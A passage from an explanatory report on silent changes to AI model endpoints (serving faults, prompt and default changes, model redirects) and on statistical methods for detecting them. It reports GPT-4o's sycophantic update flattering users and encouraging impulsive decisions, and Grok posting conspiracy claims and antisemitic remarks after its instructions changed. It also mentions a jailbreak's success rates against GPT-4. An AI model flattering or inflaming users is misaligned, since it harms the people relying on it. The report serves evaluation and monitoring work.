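| Wrong candidates for the next token | Haiku 3.5; Opus 3; possibly Sonnet 4 | From 26 August to early September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | Anthropic's own |

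An evaluator could easily have run a benchmark in these weeks without noticing anything. At a rate of 0.8%, about four questions in a test of 500 would have gone to the wrong servers. If all four had changed from right to wrong, the score would have fallen by 0.8 points. At 16%, about 80 questions would have gone to the wrong servers. Accuracy on those 80 would have had to fall by about 31 points to lower the total score by 5 points, which is roughly how far two runs of such a test can differ by chance. Anthropic published the share of requests it had misrouted but no estimate of the resulting loss of accuracy. Long agentic tasks were probably more exposed than single questions because of the sticky routing.

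The second fault was easier to spot, but only for someone who read the answers and saw the stray Thai word, because a scoring program would record only another failed coding task.

Pinning a snapshot would not have helped with any of the three faults, because Anthropic promises a fixed model version behind each model ID, but not a fixed router or fixed sampling code. Using Bedrock or Vertex AI would have helped a good deal. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 traffic on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI, and the other two faults affected neither service. Anyone who got different results from the same snapshot on two platforms would at least have had reason to suspect the serving stack.

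### Slow detection and corrected dates

Users waited a long time to hear about unplanned faults. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded in *Anthropic status* that Anthropic first reported a problem with Opus 4 and 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours, then added the Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 problems on about 9 September. The routing fault had begun five weeks earlier.

The early notices were also incomplete. Anthropic first said that the routing fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests until 4 September, when it had rolled out a fix. It later reported in its postmortem that the fault affected 16% of these requests in the worst hour, and that the rollout only began on 4 September, finishing on 16 September on Anthropic's own platform and 18 September on Bedrock. The company's status record, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list Opus 3 as affected until 12 September. An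 evaluator who discarded results based on the dates in the first notice would have kept some faulty ones.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations before each deployment, had engineers try the model by hand and released changes to a small group first. In a passage that Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, the company admits that these evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. This recovery makes benchmarks less sensitive to faults in the serving stack, because a model can produce a wrong token, correct itself and still be marked correct.

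Anthropic also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules slowed the search for the cause, since they limit when engineers may look at conversations that users have not reported. The symptoms differed by platform, so the complaints did not point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's change in traffic balancing. The company has since promised to use more sensitive evaluations and to run them continuously on the servers that customers use, which tests before release can't cover.

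Providers also change the serving stack deliberately, far more often than they introduce faults. In July 2026 OpenAI described how it had made GPT-5.6 cheaper to run. It changed the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on the chips, the settings for grouping requests and dividing work among processors, and the draft model, a small model that proposes tokens for the large one to check. One set of changes made token generation more than 15% more efficient. OpenAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol to generate and test configurations, because there were too many for engineers to work through by hand. These changes don't necessarily make answers worse. A draft model, for example, doesn't change the output probabilities if the checking is exact. But an evaluator who ran the same test before and after the changes would be comparing two serving stacks under one model name. Automated tuning can make such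 changes routine.

### Defaults and system prompts

In spring 2026 Claude users complained again, this time mostly about Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported canceled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes to the product.

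On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because at the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. On 26 March, it changed the program to delete the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, which was meant to save users money. A bug made the program keep deleting the reasoning at every turn, so Claude continued working while progressively losing the record of why it had done things. On 16 April, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It reversed the first change on 7 April, fixed the second on 10 April and withdrew the third on 20 April.

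Evaluators can learn the most from the length limit. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss of quality. During the investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single 500-question run would usually be too noisy to detect a drop of that size. The deletion bug was hard to find because it occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and automated tests rarely leave sessions idle that long. Two unrelated internal changes also kept Anthropic's engineers from reproducing it at first.

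Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so benchmarks that called the model directly should have given the same scores as before. Benchmarks that ran through Claude Code or were built on the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for making agents, could have been affected. Setting the reasoning effort explicitly would have avoided the first change. Pinning the model snapshot would have made no difference, but recording the Claude Code version would have helped date the problem, since Anthropic tied its fixes to numbered releases.

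Running an old version of a coding agent may not preserve its old behavior. In 2026 OpenAI cut the default input limit for GPT-5.6 in its coding agent, Codex, from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. One user reported on GitHub that a version of Codex released before the change had also received the lower limit from OpenAI's servers. With the lower limit, the agent summarizes or drops its earlier history sooner, which can affect long tasks without affecting short ones.

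Anthropic explained Claude Code's new effort setting in a message inside the program, but users learned about the deletion bug only from the postmortem. LeadDev quotes Rajesh Jethwa, technology chief of the software consultancy Digiterre, who welcomed the postmortem but noted that it came about seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic also wrote that "We never intentionally degrade our models", but it had knowingly chosen a default that scored slightly lower in its own tests in exchange for speed. That choice is consistent with the assurance only if "models" excludes the product's settings, so evaluators should not assume that such assurances cover settings.

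xAI has reported more drastic effects from changed instructions. Its model Grok answers posts on the social network X when users mention it. In May 2025 the bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorization early on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

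Less than two months later, the bot posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler. xAI traced this to an update on the night of 7 July that restored old instructions for about 16 hours. These included directions to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people. xAI found the responsible lines by testing the instructions separately. It said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

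Someone testing the bot on X would have seen its political answers change suddenly, but would have had little reason to expect a change in its mathematics. Pinning the model version would not have protected that test, because the changed text came from outside the model. An evaluator who used xAI's API with their own prompt would have bypassed the bot's instructions. xAI gave no warning in either case and could hardly have done so. Because xAI decided to publish the prompts, outsiders can look for later changes. However, the July instructions entered through separate code, so the published file may not contain everything the model receives.

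### Different weights under the same name

In all these cases the model itself stayed the same, but in April 2025 OpenAI changed the model when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new training aimed at personality and helpfulness. In the April update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. The new version validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

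OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday, it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Daily tests of "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT over this period could therefore have covered the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again.

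Standard benchmarks would probably have shown little of the change. OpenAI's offline evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were good. To catch the change, an outside evaluator would have needed to run a sycophancy test during the four or five days when it was in place.

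OpenAI's account concerns ChatGPT. Testing a dated GPT-4o snapshot through the API would have avoided the update, but it would have measured a different model from the one the public was using. OpenAI did not announce the change proactively because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes had contained too little information. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

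A few days later, a dated name did not give this protection at Google. On 6 May 2025, Google released a new preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06, and redirected the earlier name, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, to it. Google's announcement that day confirmed the redirect and told developers they didn't need to do anything. This may have been convenient for applications, but an evaluator who had followed the usual advice and chosen a dated name would have got the May model's answers under the March label. Scores could have risen or fallen, with a rise most likely on coding benchmarks, since Google had presented the new version mainly as better at coding. Because Google gave notice only on the day of the change, anyone who still needed a last run of the March version was too late.

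Hosts also redirect requests for open-weight models. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts such models, began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B. Both come from the French developer Mistral, but the second belongs to a later generation and has about twice as many parameters. Outside researchers monitoring the endpoint detected the switch. Even if Together notified its customers, a benchmark script that used the old name would have kept running and received normal-looking answers. The score might well have improved, and the person running the benchmark might have credited the improvement to a new prompt or scaffold.

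The old name already specified the developer, size and version, so there was no more specific name to pin. But unlike in Google's case, the original weights were still public.

### Faults that nobody reports

Providers' reports can establish that a change happened, and often why. They are a poor guide to how often such changes happen, because a company has to notice a fault, trace it and decide to publish it. Users' complaints started the main investigations at Anthropic in 2025 and 2026. Complaints are most likely when a fault is annoying and affects a popular product. A fault that lowered a chemistry benchmark score by two points, or made a model slightly more willing to answer dangerous questions, might never lead to a complaint.

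Some faults become public only by chance. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting many evaluators were using to get stable results. It described the problem nine months later in the postmortem, and only because the workaround had contributed to a new fault.

A company's explanation can also be incomplete or uncertain. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the April update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not mention that expert testers had sensed a problem before the launch, which OpenAI disclosed in a longer account on 2 May. Anthropic never reproduced its token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution, so it doesn't know whether that model was affected.

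Status notices usually contain much less information. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance*. The first message listed three affected parts of the API, including the batch service that evaluators use for large tests, but gave no cause. "Degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow responses, failed requests or worse answers, and only worse answers would invalidate a completed test.

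Comparing companies by their number of published incidents would also be unfair. Anthropic features heavily in this history partly because it has explained its faults in detail, and a provider that published nothing would look more stable. The lack of an incident report for the week of a test is weak evidence that the endpoint stayed the same.

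## Measuring whether one endpoint has changed over time

Outsiders can check for changes the provider hasn't reported by sending an endpoint the same requests at different times and comparing the answers. Researchers first did this with whole benchmarks, which are expensive to repeat and whose results are easy to misread. Since 2025 they have also had methods that need only one token per request and cost a few dollars a year or less.

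### A toxicity grader that changed

One of the clearest early cases involved a grader, Perspective, rather than a language model under test. Perspective is a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count scores above 0.5 as toxic. RealToxicityPrompts used it to select about 100,000 sentences, 25,000 from each quarter of the scale, and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. In a test, a model continues the prompt and Perspective scores the model's text.

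In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored the same sentences with Perspective in February 2023 and compared the results with the published scores, which dated from before September 2020. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%), and the number of sentences in the top quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to 5,228. Since the sentences were the same, the scorer must have changed. Perspective's operator retrains it often and seems to have released some updates without a formal announcement.

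The changes also affected published comparisons. HELM, a large public benchmark, listed toxicity results for 37 language models and did not rescore older entries when Perspective changed. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' saved answers. The share of toxic answers changed for 13 models, which led to 24 changes in the ranking from least to most toxic. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its share of toxic answers fell only from 10.7% to 9.0%.

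Some papers made the problem worse by keeping the old scores for the prompts and getting new scores for the continuations. The "toxic" group then included thousands of prompts that the newer version of Perspective scored as mild. Models tend to continue mild prompts mildly, so they looked less toxic than they would have if either version had been used throughout. Rescoring all the text with one version fixes this, and anyone who saved the model's continuations can do it even if the model has since been retired.

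### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is the best-known comparison of a language model with an earlier version of itself. It compared OpenAI's dated March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. The study measured how much an update can change a model's behavior, which is what users of an alias experience when the provider points it to a new snapshot. It did not detect a silent change, since the snapshots had different names.

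One task was to say whether a number is prime, after thinking step by step. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 got 97.6% of 500 questions right in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Many people already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and they took this as proof.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University replied in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, with *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a program that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% and one that always answered "no" would have scored zero. They tested the snapshots on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that both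 versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

In a revised version from October 2023, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers. Their breakdown of the answers gives these scores:

| Snapshot | Primes right | Composites right | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
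| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

The GPT-4 rows clearly show the flipped guess. But the March version also got 70% of the composites right, which conflicts with the claim that it nearly always guessed "prime". The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30, to rule out shortcuts, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000. About 67% of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all others prime would get every prime right and score 84% overall, the same as GPT-4 in March.

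This match doesn't prove that GPT-4 only looked at the last digit. Chen and colleagues read eight of its March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor found that the March answers listed the possible divisors and then rejected them all without dividing. Either way, the 84% is weak evidence that the March model could test for primes, so the fall to 51% is weak evidence that the June model had lost that ability.

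The code results had a similar problem. Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and sent GPT-4's answers straight to the site's automatic judge. The share that passed fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had usually written working code, but it added formatting marks that the judge rejected, although the prompt asked for code only. Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study had never checked whether the code itself was correct. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text in their revision, the June version passed 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for March. With only 50 problems, that gain is only slightly larger than chance could explain, but there is no sign of a decline in coding.

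Other results are harder to explain by the scoring. Chen and colleagues tried a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, on 100 questions that the models were supposed to refuse. GPT-4 gave direct answers to 78% in March and 31% in June. A safety evaluation run in March would therefore have greatly overstated how easy the June model was to misuse.

The study also repeated its survey of 1,506 opinion questions on each snapshot, a control that many such comparisons lack. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to 27% of the questions between the March and June snapshots. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8% of the questions, and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0%. Without the repeat runs, a reader couldn't tell how much of the 27% was random variation between runs.

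### Changed behavior and lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor based their reply on the distinction between capability and behavior. A model has a capability if it can do a task when given some suitable prompt. Its behavior is how it responds to the prompt it actually gets. They argued that a model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Developers don't repeat this stage for a finished model. Fine-tuning is cheap, happens often and mainly affects behavior, so an update should change how a model responds much more than what it can do.

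Another of Chen and colleagues' tasks fits this account. They asked the models to count the "happy numbers" in a short interval. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. With an instruction to think step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without that instruction, it was 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June, so the June version was no worse at answering directly. With the instruction, the average length of its answers had dropped from 2,163 characters to 10, because it had stopped writing out the steps, and it had lost nearly all the benefit of doing so.

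In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said they had found "no evidence of capability degradation" and that users needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same abilities. This is a weaker claim than saying that all the abilities remained. One working prompt is enough to show that an ability survives, but showing that it is gone requires trying many reasonable prompts without success, which neither side did.

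The argument from pre-training doesn't apply when a host switches to a quantized copy or redirects requests to another model. It is also weaker for current models, because developers now build much of a model's reasoning ability in post-training.

A change in a model's behavior is enough to cause trouble for someone repeating a test, even if the model's capability is the same. The old prompt no longer gives the old score, and rewriting the prompt until the score comes back makes it a different test. The distinction between behavior and capability matters more when the evaluator draws conclusions. Results from one prompt can show that the prompt now scores 35%, but not that the model can no longer count happy numbers.

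### The cost of repeating a benchmark

Comparing two snapshots shows how an endpoint differs between two dates, but catching an unannounced change takes regular measurements, which are expensive to make with benchmarks. Jacob Phillips's project DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a smaller form of HELM. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Phillips stopped it after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Split across the five models, that is about $365 a year each, which is little for a company but a lot for a volunteer who wants to cover hundreds of endpoints.

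Benchmarks are also poor at detecting small changes in an endpoint. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. Two runs of a 500-question test can be compared to within 5 points, and narrowing that to 1 point takes 25 times as many questions, or 12,500 per run.

As of November 2026, AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection* described coding tests on every listed model every four hours, with hourly probes for sharp drops. The site uses a statistical method that adds up small shortfalls over time to detect a lasting decline that no single run would reveal. Users can get an email when a model's coding score falls five points in a week. This suits people who want to know whether a coding model has become worse, but is less useful to an evaluator who needs to detect any change, including changes that don't affect coding. HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says that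 new evaluations ended on 1 June 2026 and warns that HELM's tests may break as outside APIs change.

### Tracking logprobs

A cheaper approach is to look at the model's probabilities instead of its answers. Grading an answer gives a single yes or no, while the logprobs for one token give up to 20 precise numbers, and almost any change to the weights or the serving stack will move them a little. But they also move when nothing has changed, because identical requests can run on different chips and alongside different traffic, so an evaluator can't simply check whether today's numbers equal yesterday's.

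Chauvin and colleagues solve this by comparing averages, a method they call logprob tracking. They send a very short prompt, the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output with the logprobs of the most probable candidates. They repeat the request N times in each of two periods. If a candidate is missing from one response, they give it the lowest logprob in that response, since its true value can't be higher. They then average each token's logprob within each period and calculate

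S = (1/n) × Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|,

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average logprobs of token i in the first and second periods, and n is the number of different tokens seen.

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their average logprobs are −0.4 and −1.2 in the first period and −0.7 and −0.9 in the second. Each average changes by 0.3, so S = (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. The first token's probability falls from about 67% to 50%, and the second's rises from about 30% to 41%. The first token is still more probable, so at temperature zero the endpoint would return the same text as before, and comparing only the text would miss the change.

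Whether 0.3 is large depends on how much S varies by chance, which a permutation test can estimate. The test pools all 2N responses, splits them at random into two groups of N and recalculates S, repeating this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits in which S is at least as large as the original. If the endpoint hasn't changed, it doesn't matter when each response was collected, so a random split should often give an S as large as the original.

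If the example has ten responses from each period, and the logprobs don't fluctuate within a period, a shuffle that swaps three responses from each group gives averages of −0.49 and −0.61 for the first token and −1.11 and −0.99 for the second, so S falls to 0.12. Of the 184,756 ways to split twenty responses into two groups of ten, only the original split and the same split with the groups exchanged give 0.3, so chance is a very poor explanation for the difference. If the logprobs fluctuated a lot within each period, many shuffles would reach 0.3, and the same S would be weak evidence of a change.

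S gives every token equal weight, even one with a probability of one in ten thousand, so the method can detect changes that would hardly ever affect an answer.

### Testing the method on known changes

To find out how small a change the method can detect, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange, which makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies are trained for another 1 to 512 steps, some have a fraction of their weights removed, and some have random noise added to their weights. The researchers applied the benchmark to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed their requests with simulated traffic, so that the logprobs would fluctuate as they do on a real server.

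They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that comparing the original with an altered copy gives a higher statistic than comparing it with itself. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. They also tested two alternatives: Model Equality Testing, which compares the wording of longer answers, and a set of 100 algebra questions from MMLU.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost of hourly sampling for a year | Smallest share of weights removed that it detected reliably |
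|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 | 0.1% or less |
| MMLU algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 | 6% |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 | 50% |

The first two intervals overlap, so on overall AUC alone logprob tracking isn't clearly better than the algebra questions, but it is cheaper and more sensitive to small changes. The costs assume GPT-4.1's prices, and $0.14 pays for one request an hour, so collecting ten responses takes ten hours. All the methods had trouble with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. One step of LoRA moved the weights of the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary fine-tuning.

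### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 real endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They compared each set of 24 responses, roughly one day's worth, with the previous 24. Because they did not know when real changes had happened, they set a strict rule and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have typically moved by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.3 in the example would not have counted.

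Even so, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Combining the months of monitoring for each group gives these rates:

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined monitoring time | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 years | 0 | 0 |
| xAI and Azure | 18 | 4.4 years | 3 | 0.7 |
| Seven services with open-weight models | 152 | 31.5 years | 34 | 1.1 |

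Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes. They made up most of the sample, but their rate of change per endpoint was also about four times that of the other three providers combined. Public weights evidently don't guarantee a stable endpoint. Rates also varied widely among hosts. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 years of combined monitoring, and Hyperbolic had none in 1.8 years.

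The study detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints over 6.9 endpoint-years. This is probably not just luck, since the average rate for the whole study would have produced about six. But the result is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year, and it would be sensible to allow for a higher rate because changes at one company tend to affect several endpoints together. The strict rule could also have missed smaller changes.

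One of the suspected changes affected GPT-4o on Azure, while the GPT-4o snapshot shown from OpenAI's own service stayed steady. Azure might have changed its serving software, or the general model name might have started pointing to a different snapshot, but logprobs can't distinguish between these explanations.

Nobody has confirmed the 37 changes. The researchers wrote to some of the providers about the earlier ones. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Two of the 37 appeared at both a free and a paid endpoint for the same model, so the number of separate events is a little lower. At least one change looks harmless. On a small model at Chutes, the token names changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial tokenizer edit.

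### Inputs on the border between two answers

Most endpoints don't return logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these endpoints, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), that needs only the returned text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens tie, or nearly tie, as the most probable first token.

Temperature explains why such prompts are useful. If only tokens A and B matter, and A's logprob is higher than B's by a gap g, the endpoint returns A with probability

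p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T)),

where T is the temperature. Suppose A and B tie exactly, and then a tiny change to the model gives A a lead of 0.01. At temperature 1, the probability of A rises from 50% to 50.25%, and an evaluator would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%, and a handful of samples is enough.

On an ordinary prompt, a low temperature makes a change harder to detect. If A leads by 2, the endpoint returns A almost every time at temperature 0.001, both before and after the change. The paper proves a general version of this. In the two-token case, the information one sample gives about a small shift in the gap is p(1 − p)/T². If the tokens are exactly tied, p(1 − p) stays at 1/4, so the information grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero. Otherwise, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than T², and the information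 falls to zero.

Exact ties happen because the computer rounds the numbers. With unlimited decimals, they would almost never occur. Near-ties can act like ties, because small fluctuations between requests can tip them either way. To find these border inputs, Chauvin and colleagues send many one-token prompts at temperature zero, three times each, and keep those that produce more than one answer. In tests on nine small open-weight models, 20,000 prompts yielded between 105 and 1,182 border inputs, depending on the model.

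### Three samples and five prompts

After finding some border inputs, the evaluator samples each one 50 times and records the set of tokens the model returns, called the support. Later, the evaluator takes a few new samples and checks whether the set is still the same. If an input used to give both A and B and now gives only A, or gives a new token C, the model may have changed.

With three new samples, this simple test often gives false positives. Suppose the endpoint hasn't changed and still returns A or B with equal probability. The chance that all three samples are A is (1/2)³, or 12.5%, and the chance that all three are B is the same. The 50 reference samples will almost certainly include both tokens, so in 25% of checks the new samples lack one of them and the test reports a change that didn't happen. The initial search misses a quarter of even two-way ties for the same reason, but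 this does little harm because there are others to find.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues measure how far each of five prompts' new answers are from its reference answers, then average the five distances. They use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's old and new frequencies. Reporting a change whenever any of the five prompts shows a mismatch would raise the false alarm rate on an unchanged endpoint from 25% for one prompt to 76% (1 − 0.75⁵).

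For an even tie, the distance on one prompt works out as follows:

| New samples | Chance if nothing has changed | Distance from a 50/50 reference |
|---|---|---|
| Two of one token, one of the other | 75% | 1/6 |
| All three the same | 25% | 1/2 |

An unchanged endpoint therefore has an expected average distance of 0.75 × 1/6 + 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.25. The average reaches 0.5 only if each of the five prompts gives three identical answers, which has a probability of 0.25⁵, or about one in a thousand. If a change breaks all five ties so that each prompt always gives one of its two old tokens, the average is always 0.5. If the prompts start giving entirely new tokens, the average is 1.

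Fifteen samples of a single prompt would cost the same and produce even fewer false alarms. But the tie on that prompt can remain after the endpoint changes, and then no number of samples on it will reveal the change. Using five prompts gives five chances to detect it. In the researchers' tests, five prompts with ten samples each did better than one prompt with fifty.

On an extended version of TinyChange, B3IT achieved an AUC of 0.9 using five prompts with three samples each. Hourly checks with this setup cost $2.2 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, reached an AUC of 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT costs more than logprob tracking mainly because each hourly check takes 15 requests instead of one.

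Chauvin and colleagues also ran B3IT on commercial endpoints. They found border inputs on 53 of 93 candidates and checked those 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They reported a change if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four, so one unusual day could not trigger a report. Eight endpoints met this rule. Together AI had announced one of the eight changes, the redirect of a Mistral model, in its changelog, which is rare independent confirmation that the method works on commercial endpoints. Two others, both for DeepSeek-V3-0324 at smaller hosts, may have been similar substitutions, since Together had redirected the same model at about that time.

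Eight changes in 23 days on 53 endpoints is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, more than twice the rate measured with logprob tracking for open-weight models. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they come from different endpoints and rules, and 23 days is a short period.

### What the cheap methods miss

Both methods detect that something changed, but not what. A new graphics driver, a different system prompt, a quantized copy and a new model can all change the first token. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose any of these, since each can affect reproducibility. But a detected change doesn't show whether a benchmark score has changed, or by how much. They suggest using frequent cheap checks to decide when a more thorough test is worth paying for.

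Faults that affect only some requests, such as Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, are harder to detect. That fault hit 0.8% of requests at first, so a window of 24 responses would usually contain no affected ones. Even if its peak rate of 16% had lasted all day, the window would contain about four, and the average would move by only a sixth of the difference between good and bad servers. Checking only the first token also misses changes that appear later in an answer, such as a host making the model stop sooner at busy times.

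A more serious limit is that many endpoints don't return logprobs. Chauvin and colleagues tried 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, and found that 164 (23%) returned them. An endpoint can also stop returning them. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that requests for logprobs from GPT-5.2 had worked until a few days earlier but were now failing.

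Hosts can also refuse requests for very short outputs. On 24 September 2025, during the monitoring, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when users reached them through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At GPT-4.1's prices, this would raise the cost of hourly logprob tracking from $0.14 to about $1.70 a year. A host that wanted to hide a change could, for instance, recognize the letter "x" and return stored logprobs. Varying the prompts would make that harder, and there is no evidence that any host has tried it.

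B3IT works on more endpoints than logprob tracking. In a separate survey, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input on 102 of 131 inexpensive endpoints, or 78%. Two others, which served OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models on Amazon Bedrock, hid the models' reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token. Temperature zero is also less straightforward than the theory assumes. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than just above it, and has no firm explanation.

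The larger problem for B3IT is that newer proprietary models have dropped the temperature setting. Some return an error, which makes the problem obvious, as a developer reported for gpt-5-nano in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*. OpenRouter says that the setting is ignored for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says the same of Claude Sonnet 5. A monitoring script that requested temperature zero would receive normal answers sampled at the default temperature. It would then treat the many prompts with varying answers as border inputs, although they would have little of the sensitivity that makes the method work.

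For such models, an outsider has to compare answers at the default temperature. Model Equality Testing does this but costs much more for the same accuracy. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, May 2026) presents another monitor based on the distribution of outputs. The lowest-cost methods therefore work best on open-weight models at third-party hosts, where an evaluator who suspects a change can also download the weights and check.

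## Comparing hosts that serve the same open weights

Monitoring one endpoint can show that it has changed, but not whether it originally served the right model. When the weights are public, an evaluator can also compare hosts with one another, or with a copy running on hardware the evaluator controls. These comparisons have shown large differences between endpoints that carry the same model name.

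### What hosts do differently

Hosts can cut costs by quantizing the weights. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) reports that in October 2026, some hosts on OpenRouter declared precisions from 16 bits down to 4, while others declared none, and that prices for a single model varied up to thirtyfold.

Hosts also differ in the chat template, which turns a conversation into the text the model receives, with markers for who is speaking. A wrong template usually causes no error message, but the model may answer worse because it wasn't trained on that format. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot AI's official results for its Kimi K2 model using the open-source inference engine vLLM. It recommends only copies of the model with chat templates from after a particular update, so people who downloaded Kimi K2 before and after that update could get different results from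 the same weights.

A host may also add its own system prompt. Hosts charge by the token, so the extra text often shows up in the billed token count. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used token counts to check 75 open-weight endpoints on OpenRouter. Parikh reports that 44% of the endpoints departed from the official template.

Hosts also differ in how long an answer they allow. Epoch AI found that SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut answers off below their advertised limits, even when the request allowed more tokens. Testing OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b properly on GPQA-Diamond requires more than 32,000 tokens of output, so Epoch AI had to drop hosts with lower limits from that test.

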